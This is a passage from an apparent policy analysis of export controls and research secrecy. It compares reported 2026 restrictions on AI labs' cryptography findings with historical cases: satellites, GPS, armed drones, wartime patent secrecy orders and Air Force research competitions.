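The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

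In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They did not mention a request or a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

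In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop academics from publishing. In 2026 the companies were already withholding their findings, and the NSA's reported request was about whether they should look for weaknesses at all. The NSA also had mixed motives, since it protects American systems but exploits flaws in other people's. Soghoian (2026) asks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence either way.

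### Careful disclosure without a slowdown

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should hold back a dangerous discovery while others assess it and prepare a fix. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and a pause would stop those attempts. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few companies. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, though her argument does not depend on it.

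The history supports her on independent discovery. Academics reinvented the British methods within four years, and in 2026 two competing companies separately found weaknesses within months. The IBM case shows that rediscovery can take much longer, but in 1974 few people outside government were looking. Several companies can now use AI models to work on the problem.

Goldwasser's argument is less convincing about theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and build on it. If American research is China's quickest route to an attack, a pause would delay China too. The pause would be worthwhile only if defenders used the time to replace the weak encryption, and they can do much of that without further research. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A pause of a few months during that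 work is easier to defend than a permanent restriction, although it would also delay the discovery of any flaws in the replacements.

Secrecy about the findings also causes problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and bring down important systems. As he understands it, the experts who could calm them are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

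The secret may not have been well kept either. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to break 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but officials cannot easily tell the public which algorithms to replace without also showing adversaries where to look for the weakness.

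### A model on a guarded server

A frontier model whose weights never leave the developer's servers is much easier to control than PGP was. Zimmermann's program was useful to anyone who had a copy, and readers of the published research could write their own. Customers who query the model have no copy to keep or pass on, and rebuilding it from a published description would take a great many chips.

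Volunteers also could not carry a frontier model abroad in books. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Printed at 1,000 to a page, they would fill 2.8 billion pages, but at one byte each they would fit on a single hard drive. Given a fast enough connection, a thief who got into the servers could take a model of that size about as easily as someone in 1991 could copy PGP, so the control depends almost entirely on the company's security.

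It also gives governments the power to cut off existing users, which they never had over encryption. Officials could not recall PGP, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it immediately disabled the models for everyone. Netscape, by contrast, could offer strong encryption to its American customers while selling a weaker version abroad.

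A company could prepare for such orders by checking its customers' identities, or by offering foreigners a version with fewer dangerous abilities. The second option would resemble the 40-bit browser, though it should not create flaws like FREAK, which arose because two computers had to agree on an encryption method and an attacker could make them choose the weakest one. But foreign customers might switch to another supplier, as German banks did when they chose Brokat. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at hacking, but the gap is narrowing.

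Guarding a model's servers also does little to contain what the model has already discovered. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are mathematical, and someone who understands them may be able to explain them in a few pages. A government can secure the model and still have the problem the NSA had with Merkle's paper, which a single reviewer with a copy was able to make public.

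## Historical cases: satellites, satellite navigation and armed drones

A government can block exports of satellites and armed drones more easily than the spread of a mathematical discovery, because it can forbid factories to sell the hardware, while a discovery can be written down in a few pages. A buyer that is refused can go without, build its own, or find another seller. The United States tried to restrict foreign access to communications satellites, accurate satellite navigation and armed drones. Other suppliers eventually appeared in all three fields, though some would have appeared anyway.

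### Agreement among suppliers

A refusal to sell has little effect if another country sells the same thing. Suppose five countries make a certain machine tool and four refuse to sell it to a hostile state. The state buys it from the fifth, whose manufacturers gain the sales that the other four gave up. If all five refuse, the state has to smuggle the machine or learn to make it.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. It had 17 member states when they began negotiating a replacement in 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members kept common lists of goods that they would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could block an exception. COCOM had a big advantage because its members made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union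 wanted and agreed on who the adversary was. Even so, one breach could do a lot of damage. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, although both their governments belonged to COCOM.

It is hard to say how long COCOM delayed Soviet technology, because central planning would have held it back in any case.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM in 1996. It is voluntary and has 42 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Members share information and agree on control lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so one can sell what another has refused. China is not a member. Russia is, and it can block any decision because all of them require consensus, a rule that the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* finds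 in all four of the main supplier groups. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar lists in 2025. A growing number of states, and the EU, responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own.

### Communications satellites

The United States regulated commercial satellites as weapons from 1976 until 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. That year, a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more Chinese launches, so experts from Loral, its competitor Hughes and other companies joined a review of the failure. No US officials took part. Congress feared that the Americans' advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles. The government fined Loral and Hughes heavily, and Congress voted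 in 1998 to return satellites to the Munitions List, starting in 1999.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the satellite export licence had not covered. Congress therefore tightened the rules on satellites because of a leak that was mainly about the rocket.

The arms rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR) also applied to American parts inside foreign products. A French company that used one American component needed Washington's permission to launch its satellite from China. From 2002, Alcatel Space had a policy of building "ITAR-free" communications satellites to avoid this requirement, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. Another European company, EADS, developed a satellite motor without controlled American parts. The first ITAR-free satellite was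 launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

American manufacturers said the rules were severely damaging their business. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) reported, citing a trade association, that the American share of the world market had fallen from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory reported a drop from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review, drawing partly on conversations with satellite executives, estimated the loss since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion and reported that Alcatel's share had doubled to over 20 percent by 2004.

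Hoffner thinks these accounts blame the rules for too much. The American share had nearly recovered by 2009, and in 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List, it reached 69 percent, higher than before 1999. Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) had reported fears that the industry might never regain its dominance.

The timing is also wrong, because the industry's statistics record the revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites that produced the high American share in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the arms rules applied. Revenue from the first ITAR-free satellite does not appear in these statistics until 2005, so sales of such satellites cannot explain a low American share from 2002 to 2004. The fall that the Los Angeles Times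 reported came too soon for the 1999 rules to have caused it, unless the trade association was counting new orders.

The collapse of the dot-com boom better explains much of the decline. A worldwide slump does not necessarily reduce one country's share, but this one hit American satellite projects especially hard. Iridium, an American operator, had launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which probably made the late 1990s an unusually good time for American manufacturers. Iridium and Globalstar then went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large constellation.

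The rules may still have done harm, since the American share might have been even higher without them. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. A Commerce Department survey estimated the loss at $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, or $250 million to $500 million a year. These companies wanted looser rules and had no reason to understate their losses. Even so, the loss reported in the 2007 study was only about 1 percent of American space revenue, though it equalled 17 percent of foreign sales.

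In the Commerce survey, about 10 percent of respondents said export rules had changed their spending on space research and development, and 2 percent said they had moved production or research abroad. The most common reaction, from about a quarter, was to avoid exporting controlled products. The rules seem to have hurt sales much more than innovation.

European companies also found American parts harder to replace than their advertising suggested. The State Department discovered that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable satellite marketed as ITAR-free, had always contained controlled American parts, which several suppliers had exported without licences. The manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its ITAR-free satellites by 2013.

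Congress allowed a partial reversal in a law for the 2013 fiscal year, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. They still could not go to China, and neither could a foreign satellite with any American part, however minor, so customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch still had to avoid American parts.

It is unclear how far the rules slowed Chinese development. The surveys covered lost sales, and Hoffner recommends further research on the question. The rules did not keep China out of the field, since it had launched the first satellite of its own navigation system by 2000.

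### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System, or GPS, is a US military system that anyone can use. A receiver works out its position by comparing the timing of radio signals from at least four satellites. In the 1990s the encrypted military signal was accurate to within 20 metres and the public one to about 100 metres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The Pentagon made the public signal much less accurate than it could have been by adding a random error, a practice called selective availability, to stop enemies from using GPS against the United States.

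Civilians soon learned to correct the error in the signal. A receiver at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Department of Transportation began building such a system for aircraft. Weeden (2025), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, observes that one federal agency was in effect running a programme to undo another's.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) recommended that the military deny the signal only where it was fighting, instead of degrading it worldwide. President Clinton accepted this in his policy of March 1996. He promised to end selective availability, the error added to the signal, within ten years and told the Pentagon to develop other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. The Pentagon switched off selective availability in May 2000, about six years before the deadline.

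GPS receivers shrank from the size of a truck to fit inside a phone, and one study that Weeden cites estimates that GPS brought the American economy $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. Weeden gives part of the credit to the end of selective availability, along with published technical standards and the wider boom in information technology, but the effects of these are hard to separate. Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023), in *China's BeiDou*, attribute about 90 percent of the $1.4 trillion to mobile and wireless applications, many of which required smartphones as well as a better signal.

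One remaining US export control may now be doing harm by restricting the sale of receivers that use well-known methods to resist jamming and false signals. Civilian aircraft need this protection. A pilots' and operators' group found in 2024 that false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

### Why others built their own systems

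American officials hoped that an accurate, free GPS would remove the incentive to build a competitor and leave the world relying on a system the US military controlled. But there are now three other global systems. Their dates help test the common claim that American denial created them.

| System | Work began | Global service | GPS at the time work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1976 | 1996, and again from 2011 | No satellites in orbit yet |
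| BeiDou (China) | Proposed 1983, approved 1994 | 2020 | Incomplete in 1983; public signal degraded by 1994 |
| Galileo (European Union) | Studies in the 1980s, programme from 1999 | 2016 | Public signal degraded, with a promise to stop by 2006 |

The Soviet Union started GLONASS before GPS had any satellites in orbit, so it was matching an American military system, not responding to a refusal to share it. The system decayed after the Soviet collapse, and by 2002 only 7 of its 24 satellites worked. *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022) describes GLONASS as thoroughly military and attributes its revival to Russia's wish to regain its former glory. A country that plans for war with the United States would want its own system no matter how generous American policy was.

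The Chinese government approved BeiDou in early 1994 to ease the country's "heavy reliance on foreign networks", as Zhao (2020) puts it in *Navigation system's historical timeline*. Chinese scientists had proposed a two-satellite system in 1983, and Beijing Review (2009) says that the country approved a project based on it in 1986 and tested the idea in 1989. A popular story instead traces BeiDou to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Millner and colleagues write that an unexpected disruption to GPS made the Chinese army lose track of some missiles, and that China then decided to develop BeiDou. *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, by Chan, has a similar account from a retired Chinese officer.

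The missile incident therefore cannot have started BeiDou, but it may well have persuaded China to expand a small regional system into a global one, and the officer's claim was about the global system. China was afraid from the beginning of depending on foreign suppliers, even friendly ones, whatever happened in 1996. In 2000 Russia agreed to let China use GLONASS, even to guide its weapons, but China kept building BeiDou.

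Europe's motives were more mixed. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) listed three problems with relying on foreign systems: Europe would not control a service that safety depended on, it might face high charges later, and its companies would struggle in a market that could be worth €40 billion by 2005. It also said that GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north. The worry about charges had some basis, since Pentagon officials repeatedly suggested charging users.

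The Commission thought that a joint system would probably be the cheapest option, but the United States refused to share control of GPS. This refusal probably did more to bring about Galileo than the degraded signal did, since Europe went ahead even after the Pentagon switched off selective availability. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, doubts that sharing control would have been enough, because European governments also wanted to show that they could run a major space programme without the United States. Lewis also sees no chance that Washington would have shut off GPS for Europe. That may be right, but Europe was planning a system to last decades and could not know who would be president.

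According to Weeden, American attempts to dissuade the Europeans from building Galileo only strengthened support for it. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about a plan to place Galileo's protected signal on top of a new American military one, which would have prevented the United States from jamming Galileo in wartime without also jamming its own signal. But the ministers had little say over Galileo, which was a civilian project. Once the United States accepted that Galileo would exist, it got much of what it wanted. In a 2004 agreement, Europe moved the signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

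### Armed drones and the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, created in 1987, is an informal understanding among 35 mostly Western states, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. Its members are supposed to refuse most exports of "Category I" systems, which can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. The founders were concerned with missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. They included drones because most drones at the time were one-way machines for testing missiles, or flew short surveillance missions. The same limits later applied to the American Reaper, which can stay in the air for many hours, fire its weapons and fly home.

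According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years.

The clearest evidence that refusal sent buyers elsewhere comes from Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Horowitz and colleagues report that all four asked the United States for armed drones, were refused and bought Chinese ones. China does not belong to the missile regime, but it says its exports fall just below the Category I limits.

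Some buyers might have chosen China anyway. American policy required customers to obey international humanitarian law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance of their own people, and Washington could cut off spare parts if they broke the rules. China set much looser conditions, and nine of its 11 customers were not democracies. When the United States refused a sale, it lost any say over how the buyer used armed drones, but it also avoided arming a government it distrusted. Refused buyers that turned to China also got less advanced drones, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025).

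Turkey then overtook China as the main supplier to states acquiring armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) found that 11 states acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018, nine of them from China. Another 11 did so in the next three years, of which six bought from Turkey and three from China. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ethiopia, which already flew Chinese drones, added Turkish ones.

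The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

CNAS says that America's strict adherence to the missile regime gave rise to both competitors, China and Turkey. This is more convincing for China than for Turkey, which belongs to the regime. Turkey's best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit. CNAS also attributes its sales to quick delivery and good publicity from wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. An American company could have built and exported a similar drone without breaching the regime, though it would still have needed an American arms-export licence. But Turkey had earlier tried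 and failed to buy armed drones from the United States, so American refusals may have helped to make Turkey a supplier, as well as sending it customers.

In 2016 the Obama administration tried to get other suppliers to agree on standards for drone exports. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* reports that 53 countries supported the idea, but that the talks, which China never joined, achieved nothing. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened America's own rules by treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which made them easier to export. CNAS found that the United States still rarely sold armed drones afterwards. By then buyers had good alternatives. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would judge requests for long-range drones as it judges requests for fighter aircraft,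 according to Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense*.

American restraint may still have delayed the spread of armed drones. The United States first used one in combat in 2001, and ten years later only three countries had them. While Israel and the United States dominated the market, they could keep armed drones from most other countries. Some of the delay would have happened without any controls, because China and Turkey needed years to develop drones worth buying.

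### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The missile regime's main limits do not apply to the small drones that both sides use in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers have adapted the Mavic, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, for combat, although DJI opposes military use of its products. A Mavic weighs about a kilogram. Its motors, batteries and cameras are ordinary consumer goods, and sellers cannot tell which buyers will arm the drone.

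The limits apply to range and payload, so adding AI does not bring such a drone closer to them. A drone that can lock onto a tank and finish its attack under jamming does not fly further or carry more than one that cannot. Both armies have drones that can do this. Passing the software between units is much easier than building a Reaper, and a manufacturer can install the software on hardware it already buys by the thousand.

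China has more control over the drones used in this war than the missile regime does, because Chinese companies make so many of the parts. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, reports that China has directed production towards Russia and away from Ukraine, and has restricted or closely examined Ukrainian purchases. In December 2024, China also withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. Ukraine's allies could make their own batteries and motors, but matching Chinese prices and quantities would take time, and Ukraine needs the parts now.

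Armed groups have obtained drones from a state as well as using consumer goods. CNAS lists Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian attack drones. Because one state was willing to supply these groups, other states' restraint did not keep attack drones from them.

### When refusal creates a competitor

In these cases, refusal or the fear of it sometimes made others work harder on their own technology, an effect that the simple model of a lead left out. Foreign companies also had a reason to develop products for customers who had been refused elsewhere. The extra effort may outlast the control. Galileo continued after the GPS signal improved, and Turkish manufacturers kept their customers after Washington loosened its drone rules.

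Refusal did not have this effect when nobody else could make the product, as with armed drones in the 2000s. It had less effect when a competitor still depended on parts from the country it was trying to avoid, as happened with the Spacebus 4000. Both results would be expected if, as Gilli and Gilli argue, complex weapons are difficult to copy.

Cost also discouraged rivals to GPS. The European Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion, and private investors had little reason to pay for a competitor to a free service. Only governments that put a high value on independence built global systems. Most countries kept using GPS and later added the others, because a modern phone can receive signals from all four.

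Customers of a closed AI model, like users of GPS, depend on a service that the owner's government can cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski draw this lesson from the American order of June 2026, and advise countries without a frontier developer to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Few of those countries could afford to train a frontier model, so most would have to find another supplier, as Jordan did, rather than build their own system, as the European Union did. When the United States refused to sell Jordan an armed drone, Jordan could not build one, but China already had one for sale.

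## Natural experiments on secrecy and on government direction of research

A single case history shows what happened after a government imposed a control, but rarely what would have happened without it. In a natural experiment, a real event affects some firms or inventions more than similar ones, so the less affected ones give some idea of how the others would have fared without the event.

The effect of tighter export rules on American satellite makers is hard to separate from that of the dot-com crash because there was no comparison group. Two American programmes offer better evidence. During the Second World War, the patent office forbade thousands of inventors to disclose their work. From 2018, the Air Force ran some research competitions that specified what it wanted and others in which firms could propose anything.

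### How the wartime secrecy orders worked

Congress authorised secrecy orders in July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. From 1941, an inventor who disobeyed one could go to prison for two years. Inventors could not appeal an order, but they could offer their work to the government and seek payment if they eventually got a patent.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They were much more common in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, orders covered 45 percent in cryptography and 38 percent in radar. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications that patent examiners had flagged. Any one agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, so most orders lasted until the end of the war.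 The patent office then lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

Gross excludes patents from the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret for much longer, so the results do not cover nuclear secrecy.

The orders seem to have kept new technology out of public view. They also moved firms away from the affected fields until at least 1960 and led to fewer inventions that built on earlier ones.

### Which firms changed direction

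To measure the effect on firms, Gross studied patent owners that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order during the war. The share of an owner's wartime applications in a given field that were ordered secret ranged from a small fraction to nearly all. Gross then checked whether each owner applied for any patent in that field in each five-year period after the war, compared with the early 1930s.

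The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, if all rather than none of an owner's wartime applications in a field were secret. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level. "Contractors" held contracts with the main wartime research agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

| | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | −27* | −30* | −25* |
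| Non-contractors | −40* | −38* | −26* |
| Contractors | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67* | −65* | −40* |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

Few owners were at either extreme. In a more typical comparison, an owner with half its applications in a field ordered secret would be about 12 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the early 1950s than an owner with a tenth ordered secret.

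Contractors show no loss, possibly because they could sell to the government what they could not sell to the public. Large firms also suffered less, but the evidence is weaker. When Gross looked at whether owners patented in any field, the estimate for large firms in the early 1950s was −45 points, close to the −51 points for small firms, although the large-firm estimate was too imprecise to be significant.

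The heavily affected owners as a group were not already leaving their fields in the late 1930s, which supports the view that secrecy orders caused their later exits. The evidence is weaker for the 87 owners that had patented in only one field before the war. They appear to have suffered the most, with their chance of patenting anything falling by 85 percentage points in the early 1950s. But in a version of the analysis that groups owners by their exposure to secrecy, the more exposed of these specialists were already significantly less likely to patent in the late 1930s, a decline that secrecy orders cannot explain because it began before them.

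A fall in patenting may also mean that firms kept inventing but hid their inventions. Gross thinks a real change in research is more likely, because the firms that stopped patenting were small, and large firms would normally find it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets. This inference is plausible but indirect. In August 1945, some officials feared that a peacetime version of the programme would lead inventors to hide their work.

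### Du Pont's catalogues

A firm that could not disclose an invention might also be unable to sell it. Gross tested this with the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. The test used 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945, 45 of them in secret patents.

None of the 45 secret terms appeared in the 1944 catalogue and only one appeared in the 1946 catalogue, compared with about a tenth of the other 527 terms in each catalogue. By 1955 the catalogue included similar shares of both groups, with 6 of the secret terms (13%) and 81 of the others (15%).

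This fits the idea that secrecy held products back until the orders ended, but the numbers are very small. If the secret terms had appeared at the same rate as the others, each of the two catalogues would have contained only four or five of them. The result also comes mainly from terms in other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy those inventions, rather than holding back its own.

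An American secrecy order barred National Cash Register from pursuing a patent application in Britain, so the company risked losing its patent rights there. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, reported that contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market first.

### A delay in follow-on invention

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting how many later patents cited the secret ones. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but doesn't show that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

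Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret. Patents with secrecy orders received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent in the same field and year. Gross avoided this problem by using differences in application date. Nearly all the orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy reduces follow-on invention, secret patents from 1940 should do worse, relative to open patents from the same year, than secret patents from 1945.

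Among non-contractors, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that reviewers had considered and left open. For their 1945 patents, the gap shifted by 12.9 points in favour of the secret ones, making them more likely to be cited than the open ones. Relative to open patents, secret patents from 1945 also received about 1.8 times as many citations as those from 1940. Contractors again showed no detectable loss. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, so their work may have been less isolated.

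Reviewers imposed secrecy on about 40 percent of the applications they considered in 1945, up from 25 percent in 1941. This suggests they became less choosy during the war, unless examiners were by then sending them only the strongest candidates. If they had become choosier, that alone would have made the secret patents of 1945 do better. In another check, Gross finds no detectable effect of secrecy on whether owners cited their own earlier patents. Secrecy should not affect this, since the inventions were not hidden from the people who made them.

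Most of the damage was temporary. The 1940 and 1945 groups differed by 22.7 percentage points in their chance of being cited by patents filed three years later. For patents filed ten years later, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. Gross describes this as a "lost generation" of inventions. Others eventually took up the secret ideas, but later than they would have without secrecy.

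It is much harder to say whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that demobilisation may explain. Also, 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents belonged to contractors, which show no measurable harm from secrecy.

### Whether the secrets stayed out of print

It is hard to test whether secrecy worked, because a successful secret leaves few traces. Gross took 1,143 new technical terms from the titles of wartime patents, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and tracked their use in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. The secret inventions tended to be more important, so their terms should have spread faster than those of other inventions if the secrets had leaked.

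The secret terms did not gain ground in books until 1945, after which their use rose by about 0.4 per million words compared with the other new terms. That is a large difference, since the average term appeared only about 0.2 times per million words. Terms from applications that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump.

The orders cannot account for the whole effect, because the government was also classifying its own research and would have released much of it after the war anyway. The words in patent titles are also an imperfect measure. "Penicillin," for example, first reached a patent title through a secret application, but Alexander Fleming had used it in print in 1929. Gross removed the 10% of terms that were already most common, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

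More importantly, the test covers publication but not espionage. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the unpublished design of the plutonium bomb. The test therefore provides better evidence about keeping technology from the public than from a rival with spies.

### What wartime secrecy suggests about AI

In terms of the simple model of a lead, the wartime study suggests that secrecy slowed at least some firms and fields at home (*s*) and, if the enemy relied on published work, reduced what the enemy could borrow (*e*). The study does not measure the two effects on a common scale, so it cannot show whether secrecy orders increased America's lead.

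AI advances faster than most wartime technology did. A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the time that a 1940 application took to become a patent. Open equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared in about half that time. A similar order on an AI method today might therefore still bar domestic firms from using the method after foreign firms had reinvented it. The wartime reviewers could lift an order if they found that the enemy had comparable technology, but they tended to be cautious and leave it in force.

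A secrecy order also applies to an invention only if someone has applied for a patent on it. An AI company can instead keep a training method as a trade secret. If the government started issuing orders on a wartime scale, more companies would probably do this, and other researchers would learn less even about harmless inventions. Such orders are now rare. The patent office issued 1,171 of them among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

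Small AI companies without government contracts would probably be most at risk. A company like Google, with many other products and the Pentagon as a customer, could withstand an order on one invention much more easily. The orders restricted inventions rather than people, so they provide little evidence about whether scientists would leave a country that investigated them or limited their work.

### Military inventions that governments let out

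Secrecy is only one reason to expect military technology to contribute little to later inventions. Armed forces often buy unusual products at very high prices, and their contractors have to follow accounting rules that discourage civilian firms from taking military contracts. Many researchers have concluded that military inventions spread less readily than civilian ones.

Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, tested this with about 17,700 inventions patented between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organisations with the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. Most also had many civilian patents, so Schmid could compare military and civilian inventions from broadly the same organisations. The 2,112 military inventions included a system for refuelling one drone from another.

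Later patents cited the military inventions about as often as the civilian ones. The estimated difference was 3 percent, which is far from statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out a gap of more than about 11 percent. The result is less reassuring when American patents are excluded, because the estimated gap rises to about 10 percent and the data are consistent with a gap of 20 percent. Military patents owned by government agencies did not differ significantly from those owned by companies.

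Schmid suggests that military funding may produce more than its share of technologies with many uses, as it did with computers and the internet, and that this makes up for the barriers, but the study does not test that explanation. It also compares existing patents rather than using a natural experiment, so an unmeasured difference between military and civilian inventions could be hiding an effect of the barriers.

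The data include only published patents, which exclude inventions under secrecy orders, so the result does not contradict the wartime findings. It suggests that military inventions are about as useful to other inventors as civilian ones once the government allows their publication. Secrecy therefore probably prevents more follow-on work than it would if other inventors had little use for military inventions.

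The same finding is a problem for limiting proliferation, because a rival's engineers can read a published patent too. Schmid counts citations from anyone, including other military inventors and the organisation that made the invention, so the figures do not measure how much reached civilian products. They also predate modern AI, and a reader would learn much less about a model from a patent than from its weights.

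### Letting firms choose the problem

Governments also influence innovation by deciding what researchers should work on. The US Air Force funds applied research by small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In conventional competitions, officials describe the product they want, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on an aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

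Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. They used regression discontinuity, which focuses on applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost. Winners were probably better companies to begin with, so a comparison of all winners with all losers would not show the effect of the awards.

Suppose the Air Force has enough money for 30 awards. The companies ranked 30th and 31st have almost the same score and are probably about equally good, but only the 30th gets an award. Either might do better later through luck, but luck tends to average out over many such companies. If later success jumps suddenly at the cutoff between winners and losers, the award is the likely cause.

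This comparison is valid only if nobody can push a favoured company's score above the cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects, and the budget determined the total score needed to win. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of companies just above the cutoff, and companies on either side of it had similar characteristics before the award. One of the colleagues, Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform looking good, but this method leaves less room for bias than a collection of success stories would.

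The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the average rate. Howell and colleagues treat such a contract as a sign that the military had adopted the company's technology. The award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points.

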